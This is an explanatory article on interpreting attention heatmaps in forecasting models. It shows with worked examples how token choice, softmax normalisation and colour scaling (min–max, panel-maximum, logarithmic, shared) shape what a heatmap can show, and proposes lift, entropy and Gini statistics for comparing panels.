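# Attention Heatmaps in Forecasting Models: What Scaled Weights Show and What They Cannot Prove

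## How attention weights arise in a forecasting model

Many forecasting models, including models of electricity demand, contain a mechanism called attention, which takes a weighted average of pieces of the input. An attention heatmap shows these weights as a grid of coloured cells, one for each weight, and a brighter cell usually means a larger weight. Researchers publish these heatmaps because a neural network contains few other numbers that a person can connect directly with a day, an hour or a weather reading.

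Papers on electricity load offer typical examples of attention heatmaps. *TgDLF2.0* (2022) prints several attention matrices from a load forecaster to show what the model has learned. Some are banded, some look like checkerboards, and a few have isolated bright spots. *Learning Global and Local Features of Power Load Series Through Transformer* (2024) shows the matrices of two attention layers and interprets the bright positions as the parts of the series that get more attention. The weights cannot support claims such as "the model used last Monday" or "this version relies more on temperature", though someone comparing panels from different versions of a forecaster may well draw those conclusions. Tracing a weight from the input data to the coloured cell helps explain why.

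### From a series to tokens

A forecasting model reads a stretch of past data, the lookback window, and predicts a number of future steps, the horizon. A load forecaster might read the last 168 hours and predict the next 24. It may also read covariates, which are inputs other than the past of the predicted series. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Loeff and colleagues, 2019) separates known inputs, such as the day of the week, from observed inputs, which nobody can measure in advance. Tomorrow's temperature is an observed input, so studies that use it often substitute recorded weather, which assumes a perfect weather forecast.

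Attention operates on units called tokens, and the choice of token determines what a heatmap cell can refer to. Informer, a forecasting model from 2021, uses time steps as tokens. *EMAformer* (2025) explains that in models of this type, one token typically holds all the variables at a single step. A bright cell can therefore point to an hour, but it cannot separate the temperature at that hour from the load.

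*A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduced PatchTST, which uses patches, or runs of consecutive time steps, as tokens. With a lookback window of 336 steps, a patch length of 16 and a new patch every 8 steps, the model has 42 tokens, the last of which includes 8 repeated copies of the final reading. If the data are hourly and one patch starts at midnight on Monday, four patches overlap that Monday and only two lie wholly inside it, so no single heatmap column represents that Monday. PatchTST also processes each variable separately, so its attention never compares load with temperature.

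iTransformer does the reverse and turns the whole lookback window of each variable into one token. Its heatmap can set load against temperature, but it has no time axis, and a claim about Monday has nothing in the figure to rest on.

The remaining kind of token covers the future. The load forecaster in Akamatsu and Yamanaka's *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (2026) has 24 of these tokens, one for each hour of the forecast horizon. Each token holds 15 inputs for its hour: four weather variables at each of three locations, plus three calendar variables. None contains future demand. A bright cell for one of these tokens marks all of that hour's weather and calendar data together, and Akamatsu and Yamanaka state that the weights are not importance scores for individual covariates.

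### One row of attention

The standard attention formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer architecture. The model converts each token into a vector, then multiplies that vector by learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It computes the weights from the query and the keys, then uses the weights to average the values.

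For a query q and the key k of token j, the calculation runs as follows:

score(j) = q·k(j) / √d

weight(j) = exp(score(j)) / sum of exp(score) over all available keys

output = sum of weight(j) × value(j)

Here d is the number of components in the query and key vectors. Dot products tend to grow with d, and very large scores would make the gradients of the softmax (the exponential step in the second line) too small for effective training. Dividing by √d counteracts this growth.

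Suppose four tokens stand for four past days and d is 4. The query is (1, 2, 0, 1) and Monday's key is (1, 1, 3, 1). Their dot product is 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 4, and dividing by √4 gives a score of 2. The table shows the same steps for all four days. In a real model, each value is a vector, but one number per token is enough to show the averaging.

| Token | q·k | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
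|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.644 | 3 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.237 | 1 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.087 | −2 |
| Thursday | −2 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.032 | 4 |

The exponentials add up to 11.48, and each weight is one exponential divided by that total. The output is 0.644 × 3 + 0.237 × 1 + 0.087 × (−2) + 0.032 × 4, or about 2.12. A heatmap would show the four weights as one row of cells, without the values or the output.

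Because the weights sum to one, each token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. If Monday's score fell from 2 to 1, Tuesday's weight would rise from 0.237 to about 0.40 with no change in Tuesday's key or score. Adding 10 to every score would leave all four weights unchanged, since the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A large weight therefore means that a key matched the query better than the other keys did, but the match may still be poor.

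*GraphToolbox* (2026) examines a model of French regional load in which each region takes a weighted average over its neighbours. Four regions have only one neighbour, so there is nothing to compare, and that neighbour's weight is 1 whatever the data.

### The parts around attention

A Transformer runs several attention calculations in parallel. Each one, called a head, has its own learned matrices for queries, keys and values, and another learned matrix combines the results. A feed-forward block, a small network that processes each token separately, follows the attention block. The two form a layer, and the output of one layer is the input to the next. A residual connection adds each block's input to its output, so a token's existing vector continues through the model even if attention contributes nothing to it.

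Stacked layers make a heatmap harder to read. By the second layer, the vector at Monday's position already contains information that the first layer brought in from other days, so the column label "Monday" identifies a position that holds a mixture of information from several days.

Attention is also only one route from input to forecast. In PatchTST, residual connections carry each patch forward, and a final linear layer combines all the patch vectors. Nie and colleagues also rescale each window to zero mean and unit standard deviation before it enters the model, then restore the mean and deviation in the forecast. The overall level of demand therefore reaches the output without passing through attention.

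Other architectures have fewer paths that bypass attention. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (Kim and Kim, 2026) compares PatchTST with CATS, a forecaster in which queries for future patches attend to past ones. Attention is the only input path in CATS, whereas a version of PatchTST that Kim and Kim trained without attention performs within a few percent of the full model. Similar heatmaps from these two models could therefore describe components on which the forecast depends to very different degrees.

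### From weights to a picture

The weights for one query form a row. Stacking the rows for all queries gives a matrix, usually with queries on the vertical axis and keys on the horizontal axis. It matters which axis holds the queries, because only the weights for a single query sum to one. In self-attention, the queries and keys come from the same tokens, so the matrix is square (42 by 42 for the PatchTST setup above). In cross-attention, they come from different sets of tokens, so the matrix need not be square.

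Some dark areas reflect the design of the model. The model can stop a position from attending to later positions by setting the corresponding scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those weights exactly zero. These zeros form a dark triangle that would appear with any data.

The rows of a heatmap can come from different forecasts rather than from different queries within one forecast. The model that Akamatsu and Yamanaka analyse has a single query, a summary of the past 168 hours, so each forecast produces only one row of 24 weights. Their heatmap stacks the rows from many test windows, so each column shows how the weight on one future hour varies between forecasts.

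A full set of attention matrices is usually too large to print. The original Transformer's encoder, for example, has 6 layers with 8 heads each, which makes 48 matrices for every input. Authors therefore average the matrices, and each kind of averaging removes some information.

Averaging over heads can produce a pattern that no head has. If one head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 for each. Heads also normally apply their weights to different values, which is why Lim and colleagues designed the Temporal Fusion Transformer to share values across heads. Averaging over layers combines weights on early token vectors with weights on the mixed vectors that later layers receive.

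Averaging attention weights over forecast windows shows the typical pattern but hides exceptions. *Interpretable Short-Term Electric Load Forecasting* (Nicola, Ghione and colleagues, 2026) plots attention for a university building in Palermo. Averaged over forecasts that begin at midnight, the weights peak every day at around 11:00 to 12:00. In the window that differed most from the average, which fell in the Christmas period, nearly all the attention went to a few hours on 22, 23 and 28 December.

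The last step assigns a colour to each weight. The colour scale, which the next section covers, determines whether a weight of 0.06 looks faint or bright.

### What "the model relies on X" can mean

Even with a well-labelled heatmap, the phrase "the model relies on X" runs together three questions:

- Does the attention pattern affect the forecast?
- Does input X affect the forecast?
- Does X affect the predicted quantity in the world?

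Testing whether an attention pattern affects the forecast requires changing the pattern and observing the result. *Why Attention Fails* (Liang, Zhu and Sun, 2025) reports one comparison in which PatchTST had a mean squared error of 0.277 both with and without attention. Attention was evidently unnecessary for accuracy in that case, although two models with the same average error can still differ on individual forecasts. The size of a weight is also an unreliable guide to its effect. Outside forecasting, *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) found that one internal source had less than half the average weight of another but about five times the effect on the output.

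Whether an input affects the forecast is a separate question, which researchers can investigate without attention weights. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares forecasts from Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model, with and without covariates such as temperature and solar irradiance. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues built a model that can forecast from subsets of its inputs, so researchers can calculate what each input adds.

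An input may also change the attention weights, which is easy to mistake for an effect on the forecast. When Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced the future weather inputs with their training averages, the attention profile became nearly uniform, so the weights clearly respond to the weather data. This result does not show how much the forecast depends on that response, and the researchers describe their test as a sensitivity probe, not a causal intervention.

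The causes of electricity demand are also distinct from the inputs a model relies on. *A Statistical Framework for District Energy Long-term Electric Load Forecasting* (2025) describes a campus where electricity demand rises with temperature because the cooling runs on electricity and the heating on natural gas. This would remain true even if a forecasting model had no temperature input. A model can also forecast well without a variable that physically affects demand. When Nicola and colleagues retrained their model on progressively fewer inputs, removing the weather variables reduced accuracy only slightly, while removing past demand sharply increased error. One plausible explanation is that recent demand already reflects much of the weather's effect.

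For heatmaps, causal influence means the change in a model's output when someone alters a weight, a pathway or an input and holds the rest fixed. This is a property of the model. Experiments on the model alone cannot show whether hot weather raises demand, because that depends on buildings and the people in them.

An attention heatmap on its own is diagnostic evidence. It describes the model's internal state and suggests what to test, but does not establish an effect on the output. *Graph Neural Networks for Electricity Load Forecasting* (2025) looks for seasonal shifts in the weights between regions but does not treat those weights as definitive indicators of causal influence. *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026) found that attention changes with the temporal regime, but this did not show that the connections with the largest weights improve the forecast.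 To test that claim, the researchers deleted connections and measured how much accuracy the model lost.

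## What scaling a heatmap to its own maximum keeps and loses

A plotting program colours a heatmap by converting each attention weight to a number between 0 and 1, then using that number to pick a colour from a range, such as dark blue to yellow. Plotting libraries normally do the conversion separately for each heatmap in a figure, so the same colour can stand for very different weights in neighbouring heatmaps.

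### Two scaling formulas

Panel-maximum scaling divides every weight in a panel by the largest weight in that panel. If a is a weight and c is the number that selects its colour, then:

c = a / max a

Min–max scaling also subtracts the smallest weight, so that the panel always runs from 0 to 1:

c = (a − min a) / (max a − min a)

Suppose two versions of a load forecaster each attend to the same four past days, and a figure shows one panel for each version.

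| Day | Weight in A | Weight in B | Min–max, A | Min–max, B | Panel-maximum, A | Panel-maximum, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.28 | 0.49 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Wednesday | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Thursday | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Version A spreads its attention almost evenly, while version B gives nearly half to Monday and almost nothing to Thursday. Min–max scaling produces the same heatmap for both. Any four weights that fall in equal steps from Monday to Thursday would also produce that heatmap, including 0.2503, 0.2501, 0.2499 and 0.2497.

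Min–max scaling is the usual default. Matplotlib, a standard Python plotting library, uses the minimum and maximum of the data as its colour limits unless the author supplies others. seaborn, which builds on Matplotlib, also infers the limits from the data. MATLAB heatmaps do too, according to MathWorks' *HeatmapChart Properties*. To get panel-maximum scaling in Matplotlib, an author has to set the lower limit to zero and leave the upper limit unset.

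The two formulas agree when the smallest weight in the panel is exactly zero. This happens in models that block attention to later positions, as long as the blocked cells are included when the limits are computed.

Papers do not always specify which formula they used. *MINT* (2025), a paper on models that process images and text, gives the min–max formula for its attention heatmaps. In *Beyond the Beep* (2026), Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues write only that they "normalize to [0,1]" when describing attention maps from a system that predicts car collisions. Attention weights already lie between 0 and 1, so the phrase could mean either min–max scaling or division by the maximum. Even people who know the software can confuse the two. In MathWorks' *How to access normalized data values from a normalized heatmap* (2017), a user asks for the numbers behind a heatmap with row scaling, and the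 accepted answer divides each row by its maximum, although MATLAB's documentation describes row scaling as min–max.

The choice of scaling matters most when attention is perfectly even. If all four weights are 0.25, the min–max formula divides zero by zero, so software has to use a convention. Matplotlib gives every cell the lowest colour in its range, while MATLAB's row scaling uses the middle colour. Under panel-maximum scaling, every cell would have the brightest colour.

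### What the colours still show

Both formulas preserve the order of the weights, so the brightest cell has the largest weight. Some measurements need only this order. Goldshmidt and colleagues score their maps by checking whether the brightest pixel falls inside a box that people drew around the danger. Rescaling does not move the brightest pixel, so the score is the same whichever formula they used. They also describe some models' maps as more diffuse than others. That impression does depend on the formula, because min–max scaling can make a nearly flat map look as sharp as a concentrated one.

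Only panel-maximum scaling preserves ratios, so a cell at 0.5 has half the weight of the brightest cell. *A Visual Analytics System for Improving Attention-based Traffic Forecasting Models* (2022) presents a tool that uses such a scale to show which roads a traffic model attends to. In its example, one road has about 40% of the maximum attention. That percentage alone doesn't determine the road's weight, which would be 0.20 if the maximum were 0.50 and 0.02 if it were 0.05.

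Under min–max scaling, a cell at 0.5 lies halfway between the smallest and largest weights, whatever their values. Tuesday has the same colour in both panels of the example, but its weight is 93% of Monday's in panel A and 67% in panel B. Min–max scaling does keep the relative sizes of the gaps between weights. In both panels, the drop from Monday to Tuesday equals the drop from Tuesday to Wednesday.

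Several quantities that matter for interpreting attention are missing from the min–max picture:

- The largest weight is 0.28 in panel A and 0.49 in panel B.
- The uniform baseline, the weight each day would get if attention were spread evenly, is 0.25. Monday is 0.03 above it in A and 0.24 above it in B.
- The total weight on Monday and Tuesday is 0.54 in A and 0.82 in B.

The dark end of the scale can mislead as much as the bright end. Thursday has the darkest colour in both panels, but its weight in panel A is 0.22, close to an even share. A viewer might wrongly conclude from the colour that both versions give Thursday almost no weight.

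Panel-maximum scaling does better here, since Thursday is bright in A and dark in B. But Monday has the brightest colour in both panels, so the difference between 0.28 and 0.49 is visible only indirectly, through the darker colours of the other days in B.

### Recovering the largest weight

Panel-maximum scaling discards one number, the largest weight, and a reader can sometimes work it out. The weights for one query sum to one. After division by the maximum, they sum to 1 divided by the maximum. So:

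max a = 1 / (sum of the scaled values in one complete row)

The scaled values in panel A add up to 3.57 before rounding, so the maximum weight is 1/3.57, or 0.28. In panel B they add up to 2.04, so the maximum is 0.49. Multiplying each scaled value by its panel's maximum recovers the weights. This also works after averaging over heads, because an average of rows that each sum to one also sums to one.

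In a panel with several rows, every complete row should have the same total, since the program divided them all by the same number. If the totals differ by more than rounding can explain, the panel fails at least one of the conditions for this calculation, which are a linear scale, a lower limit of zero, and rows that include every key.

Min–max scaling breaks the second condition. The scaled values in panels A and B both add up to 2, so the formula gives 0.50 for each. This is nearly right for B, whose smallest weight is close to zero, but badly wrong for A. No formula based on the heatmaps alone can be right for both panels, because the two heatmaps are identical.

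Leaving out keys also causes errors. If an author draws panel B without Monday, the remaining days have scaled values of 1, 0.52 and 0.03, and the formula gives a largest weight of 0.65 when the largest weight shown is 0.33. The traffic tool lets users hide roads that receive little attention, which is convenient on a crowded map but removes part of the row.

Non-linear scales are harder to spot. Suppose panel B showed the square root of each scaled value to brighten the darker cells. The colours would then stand for 1, 0.82, 0.59 and 0.14, and the formula would give 0.39 instead of 0.49. Matplotlib's documentation file *colormapnorms.rst* advises authors to tell viewers explicitly when they use a power-law scale like this one, since it is less familiar than a linear or logarithmic scale.

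The calculation also assumes that a reader can turn colours back into numbers, and some figures make this almost impossible. *MINT* enlarges its heatmaps with bicubic interpolation, which fills in colours between neighbouring cells. It also overlays them on a photograph at 50% opacity, so the colour at each point depends partly on the photograph.

Authors can avoid all of this by printing the two colour limits. If the scale is linear, readers can then calculate a = min + c × (max − min), and Matplotlib has a function for this. seaborn can also write the value inside each cell.

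### Scaling by row, panel or figure

The maximum in these formulas can come from one row, one panel or the whole figure. The difference is visible when A and B are the two rows of a single heatmap.

Row scaling treats each row separately, so under min–max scaling the two rows look identical, just as the separate panels did. Row scaling shows which day gets the most attention from each query and stops a row with large weights from darkening the others, but it hides how concentrated each row is.

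Panel scaling uses one maximum for both rows, here 0.49. With a lower limit of zero, row B keeps its values of 1, 0.67, 0.35 and 0.02, while row A becomes 0.57, 0.53, 0.49 and 0.45. The viewer can now see that row A is flatter and that its largest weight is smaller than row B's.

Figure scaling, also called a shared scale, applies the same mapping to every panel, so equal colours mean equal weights throughout the figure. If A and B become separate panels again, a shared scale from 0 to 0.49 gives them the same values they had as rows of one panel.

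MATLAB can also scale a heatmap by column, which can make attention weights misleading to read. For each day, column scaling gives 1 to the version with the larger weight and 0 to the other, so row A becomes 0, 0, 1, 1 and row B becomes 1, 1, 0, 0. Version A then appears to concentrate on Wednesday and Thursday, the two days it gives the least attention. The heatmap correctly shows which version gives more weight to each day, but a person who reads along a row, as people usually do with attention, will get the order backwards.

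In MATLAB, the colour bar of a heatmap with row or column scaling is labelled from 0 to 1 by default. A viewer could easily mistake the 1 for an attention weight, although it marks only the largest value in each row or column.

### When one cell dominates

A single large weight can make the rest of a panel almost unreadable. If version B had a fifth token that took 0.90 of the attention, and the four days shared the remaining 0.10 in the same proportions as before, their weights would be 0.049, 0.033, 0.017 and 0.001. Panel-maximum scaling would give the fifth token 1 and the days 0.05, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.001. All four days would look nearly black, although Monday would still have 49 times the weight of Thursday.

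The problem is worse in a large panel. In PatchTST's 42-by-42 attention matrix, one weight of 0.90 would set the scale for the other 1,763 cells. Each weight in a row with perfectly even attention would be about 0.024, in the lowest 3% of the colour range.

One remedy is clipping, which sets the upper limit below the largest weight and gives everything above that limit the same colour. seaborn's "robust" option does this by taking the limits from quantiles of the data instead of its extremes. With an upper limit of 0.05, the five tokens in the example get 1, 0.98, 0.66, 0.34 and 0.02. The days are easy to tell apart again, but Monday now looks almost as bright as a token with 18 times its weight. The formula for recovering the maximum also fails, giving 0.33 instead of 0.90. Matplotlib's documentation warns that clipped values can't be told apart from values at the limit, but the library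 can mark out-of-range values with a separate colour so that viewers at least know they exist.

Another remedy is to remove the dominant token. This is common when the token is an attention sink, which draws a large share of attention but carries little relevant information. In *CaTS-Bench*, Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues (2025) tested models that describe time series in words, and examined how one of them attends to a line plot of the data. They zeroed the attention to the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker at the start of the input, and normalised each row. They then combined the result with attention from the model's image encoder and drew it over the plot. The attention was largely diffuse and gave only weak evidence that the model attended to the line itself.

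In the five-token example, removing the dominant token restores the colours of panel B exactly, so the picture doesn't show that the four days share only a tenth of the attention. Renormalising, which divides the remaining weights by their sum so that they add up to one again, doesn't change the colours further here, because it multiplies every cell by the same factor. With or without renormalising, removing the token also makes the recovered maximum wrong, at 0.49 instead of the model's actual weight for Monday, 0.049.

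With several rows, renormalising can change the colours too. Suppose one query gives 0.90 to the sink and 0.06 and 0.04 to two days, while another gives 0.20 to the sink and 0.48 and 0.32 to the same days. After the sink is removed and each row is renormalised, both rows become 0.60 and 0.40, so the heatmap no longer shows that the second query gave each day eight times as much weight. Whether this happens in *CaTS-Bench* depends on whether the sum used to normalise each row includes the removed token. The text describes zeroing first and normalising afterwards, which would make every row sum to one. The printed formula, however, divides by a sum that does not explicitly exclude the removed token. If the sum includes it, rows with a strong sink remain dimmer than the others.

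The method of renormalising also matters. *TARAC* (2025) proposes a way to change the attention inside a model that processes images and text, after which the weights must be made to sum to one again. It divides them by the row sum, which preserves their proportions, and avoids a second softmax because that would push all the weights towards the uniform baseline. Applied to panel B, a second softmax would give 0.31, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.19, which is close to panel A. Min–max scaling would then largely hide this flattening, since the colours would be 1, 0.61, 0.28 and 0.

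Some figures combine several of these steps. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines where in an image a model attends when it searches for a named object. The paper subtracts the attention that came from the rest of the prompt, sets negative differences to zero and clips the result at the 99th percentile. It then sets two corners of the image to zero, because those positions receive high weights whatever the image contains, and rescales everything from 0 to 1. This is a reasonable way to find locations that the object's name makes more prominent. However, the final values are no longer attention weights, and readers cannot calculate the original weights from the colours.

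### Logarithmic scales

A logarithmic scale makes small weights visible without removing the dominant token from the heatmap. It gives equal ratios equal steps of colour, so the colour changes as much from 0.001 to 0.01 as from 0.01 to 0.1. If the scale runs from the smallest weight to the largest, the four days in the five-token example get colour values of 0.57, 0.51, 0.42 and 0. Wednesday now has a medium colour even though it gets less than 2% of the attention.

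A logarithmic scale with separate limits for each panel can reverse the impression that a linear scale gives. Panel A's values become 1, 0.69, 0.36 and 0, while panel B's become 1, 0.90, 0.73 and 0. B has the brighter cells, so it appears to spread attention more evenly, although its attention is more concentrated. This happens because Thursday's weight of 0.01 in panel B extends the scale downwards and pushes the other three days towards the top.

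Zeros need separate treatment on a logarithmic colour scale, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. MATLAB ignores infinite values when it sets the colour limits. Matplotlib offers a scale that is linear in a small range around zero and logarithmic outside it, and the user sets the width of that range. The width determines whether an attention weight of 0.0001 looks like zero or like a faint signal.

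Logarithmic scales work well for quantities that span many orders of magnitude. Zhou and colleagues use one in *CaTS-Bench* to show the variances of their evaluation scores across repeated runs, many of which were around one millionth. That figure does not show attention, but a row of attention weights with a strong sink can have a similarly wide range. The viewer needs to know that the scale is logarithmic.

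### Why local scaling is still useful

Scaling each panel to its own maximum makes faint structure visible, and attention in forecasting models is often faint simply because there are many tokens. With 168 hourly tokens, uniform attention gives each token a weight of about 0.006. On a scale from 0 to 1 with 256 shades, an hour with twice that weight, 0.012, would be only about two shades away, and nobody would notice the difference. It would be obvious if the panel were scaled to its own maximum.

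The load forecaster that Akamatsu and Yamanaka studied shows why scaling a heatmap to its own maximum is useful. Its attention covers 24 future hours, so an even spread would give each hour about 0.042. The three hours centred on the observed demand peak received 1.16 times their even share, or roughly 14.5% of the attention instead of 12.5%. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, every row would look uniformly dark. Yet the pattern was consistent across forecasts, whose attention profiles had an average correlation of 0.83 with the mean profile. Correlation compares the shapes of two profiles and ignores their size, so this figure supports a recurring pattern but doesn't show that the pattern is strong.

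Local scaling is therefore sensible for someone searching for patterns who will check the weights afterwards, but it is less suitable for showing that a pattern has disappeared. When Akamatsu and Yamanaka tested averaged weather inputs, the attention profile flattened and the share around the observed peak fell to the uniform level. Min–max scaling would stretch the small remaining variation across the full colour range, so the flat profile could look as structured as the original.

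## Comparing attention maps from different panels

The clearest published example of how colour scaling affects a comparison comes from pathology. *A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis* (Neidlinger, Lenz and colleagues, 2025) presents EAGLE, a system that predicts properties of a tumour from a microscope slide. Software first cuts the slide into small square tiles. Attention weights can then set how much each tile counts in a description of the whole slide, so tiles correspond to the hours or patches in a forecasting model.

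### The same models on separate and shared scales

The study compares attention from two kinds of model. CHIEF is a general model trained on more than 60,000 slides, and it gives a slide the same weights for every prediction task. ABMIL, short for attention-based multiple instance learning, learns new weights for each task. The researchers tested a standard version of ABMIL and a "gated" version, which adds a multiplicative step when calculating the weights.

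One figure places CHIEF and gated ABMIL maps of the same slides side by side, each with its own colour scale. A supplementary figure covers the same five tasks with other slides, and the two maps of each slide share a scale. On the shared scale, gated ABMIL's attention often looks close to uniform. Because the two figures use different slides, readers can't compare the same map on both scales. The study's statistics are better evidence because they cover all patients and don't depend on colour.

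| | CHIEF | ABMIL | Gated ABMIL | Even attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient (mean) | 0.702 | 0.087 | 0.104 | 0 |
| Share of tiles holding half the attention (median) | 8.4% | 44.1% | 42.0% | 50% |
| Share of tiles holding 80% of the attention (median) | 20.5% | 75.8% | 73.6% | 80% |
| Weight of the top tile (median) | 0.55% | 0.077% | 0.11% | 1/number of tiles |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every tile has the same weight and approaches 1 when a single tile has nearly all the weight. By this measure and the others, attention is close to even in both versions of ABMIL but far from even in CHIEF. Separate colour scales hide this difference because they give the top tile in each map the brightest colour, even though CHIEF's top tile typically has about five times the weight of gated ABMIL's.

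The accuracy results are consistent with this. Neidlinger and colleagues measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over 31 tasks, weighting all tiles equally scored an average of 0.720, compared with 0.723 for gated ABMIL and 0.711 for standard ABMIL, so learned weights made little difference on average. However, ABMIL was more selective on tasks that depend on visible tissue structure, such as telling two types of lung cancer apart.

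CHIEF's more concentrated attention was useful mainly for ranking tiles. EAGLE keeps only the 25 tiles with the largest CHIEF weights. It scored 0.745 when those tiles counted equally and 0.744 when they were weighted by CHIEF's attention, while 25 random tiles scored 0.703 on average. The ranking helped find informative tiles, but the exact weights within the top 25 added no measurable benefit.

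The researchers attribute ABMIL's diffuse attention to its training on whole-slide labels. Their comparison can't isolate that cause, because CHIEF and ABMIL also received tile descriptions from different image models. The statistics show that the maps differ in concentration, but the training, the inputs or both could explain the difference.

### Why a shared scale is not enough

Readers need a shared scale to compare weights by eye, but it can still mislead them when panels have different numbers of keys.

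Suppose one forecaster attends to 24 keys and gives its top key a weight of 0.10, while another attends to 96 keys and gives its top key 0.05. On a shared scale from 0 to 0.10, the second model's top key is half as bright as the first's. But if attention were spread evenly, each key would get 0.042 in the first model and 0.010 in the second, so the second model's top key stands out more relative to the other keys in its model.

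Lift measures this by dividing a weight by the uniform baseline. For a query with n available keys:

lift(j) = weight(j) / (1/n) = n × weight(j)

The first key has a lift of 2.4 and the second has a lift of 4.8.

Lift is useful because adding keys lowers weights even when nothing else changes. Suppose one key has a score of 0.94 and the rest have scores of 0. The softmax gives that key a weight of 0.10 when there are 24 keys and only 0.026 when there are 96, although the gap between its score and the others is the same. Its lift changes only from 2.4 to 2.5.

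Lift can also change when it arguably should not. If a longer lookback window adds 72 keys and the model assigns them zero weight, the key with a weight of 0.10 keeps that weight, but its lift rises from 2.4 to 9.6. Lift is therefore most reliable when two panels divide the same stretch of data into different pieces. When one panel covers more data than the other, a reader should also look at the weights.

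Here, n must count only the keys a query can attend to. In a model that blocks attention to later positions, the third position has 3 keys and the hundredth has 100, so their uniform baselines are 0.33 and 0.01. Using one baseline for the whole panel would make the early rows look far more concentrated than they are.

Authors can build the baseline into the colours by plotting lift instead of weight. A suitable palette is white at a lift of 1, with one colour for larger values and another for smaller ones. A logarithmic scale places a doubling and a halving at equal distances from white. In the four-day example from the previous section, panel A has lifts between 0.88 and 1.12 and would be almost white, while panel B has lifts between 0.04 and 1.96. A logarithmic scale cannot show zero weights, so they need a separate colour.

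### What else differs between configurations

Patch length, lookback window and covariates can all change the number of keys. A 336-hour window gives 14 keys if it is split into non-overlapping 24-hour patches, and 28 if the patches are 12 hours long. If a model with each patch length gives the same day 12% of its attention, the first map shows one cell of 0.12 and the second might show two cells of 0.06. The second map looks fainter on a shared scale, but all three cells have a lift of 1.68.

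A longer lookback window adds keys that cover new data. Moving from one week of hourly tokens to two weeks halves the uniform baseline from 0.0060 to 0.0030. It also gives the model a second occurrence of each weekday, so attention that used to go to last Monday may now be split between two Mondays. Both cells may then be dimmer than the original one, even if Mondays as a group get more attention.

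The effect of extra covariates depends on what each token represents. When each variable is a token, as in iTransformer, every covariate adds a key. If the weight on past load falls from 0.40 to 0.20 as the number of variables grows from 3 to 8, its lift over a uniform weight still rises from 1.2 to 1.6. When each token is an hour, new covariates don't change the number of keys, but they do change what each cell represents, because an hour that contained only temperature may now also contain humidity and wind.

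Panels can also differ in the set of keys over which the softmax runs. Suppose a model reads 7 series, including load and temperature, over 24 hours. If the softmax runs over time separately for each series, the uniform baseline is 0.042 and the weights for each series sum to 1, so the map can't show whether load or temperature gets more attention. If a single softmax runs over all 168 combinations of series and hour, the baseline is 0.006 and the totals for each series can be compared.

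A reader can convert the joint version into the separate version by dividing each weight by the total for its series. They can't convert it back, because a separate softmax doesn't compute how attention divides between series. Panels from the two designs can look alike even though one shows each weight as a share of attention across all series and the other as a share within a single series.

Averaging over heads, forecasts or training runs can also make a map look less concentrated. Neidlinger and colleagues avoided some of this blurring when they summarised concentration over patients and tasks. They sorted each patient's weights from largest to smallest, then averaged the weights at each rank. This preserves concentration but loses the location of the weights. For example, if one run gives two days weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and another run reverses them, averaging by day gives 0.5 and 0.5,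 while averaging by rank gives 0.9 and 0.1.

Finally, each configuration learns its own value vectors, so equal weights can add different amounts to the output.

### Statistics that allow a comparison

Several statistics reduce a row of attention weights to a single number. All of them differ between panels A and B, even though the panels' heatmaps are identical after min–max scaling.

| Statistic | Panel A | Panel B | Even attention |
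|---|---|---|---|
| Lift of Monday | 1.12 | 1.96 | 1 |
| Entropy divided by log n | 0.997 | 0.767 | 1 |
| Effective number of keys | 3.98 | 2.89 | 4 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Mass on Monday and Tuesday | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Entropy measures how widely attention is spread:

H = −sum of weight(j) × log weight(j)

A key with zero weight adds nothing to the entropy sum. Entropy is 0 when one key has all the attention and reaches its maximum, log n, when attention is spread evenly over n keys. Dividing entropy by log n therefore gives a number between 0 and 1.

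The effective number of keys is exp(H), where H is the entropy calculated with natural logarithms. It is the number of equally weighted keys that would have the same entropy. Panel B has an effective number of 2.89, so its attention is about as spread out as equal weights on three days.

The Gini coefficient comes from the Lorenz curve, which plots the running total of attention against the fraction of keys counted, from largest weight to smallest. For panel B, the total is 0.49 after one day, 0.82 after two, 0.99 after three and 1 after all four. For panel A, it is 0.28, 0.54, 0.78 and 1. Equal weights give a straight diagonal line, and the Gini coefficient is twice the area between the curve and that line.

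These statistics can disagree when the number of keys changes. The next table compares three models that each spread their attention evenly over some of their keys and give the rest zero weight.

| Statistic | 12 of 24 keys | 12 of 96 keys | 48 of 96 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of keys | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| Entropy divided by log n | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.50 |
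| Lift of each attended key | 2 | 8 | 2 |

The effective number is the right measure of how many keys get attention, since it is 12 for the first two models. The Gini coefficient and lift are better for comparing the fraction of keys that get attention, since each has the same value for the first and third models, which both attend to half of their keys. Normalised entropy differs across all three models. It is convenient for comparing panels with the same number of keys, but dividing by log n does not fully remove the effect of n.

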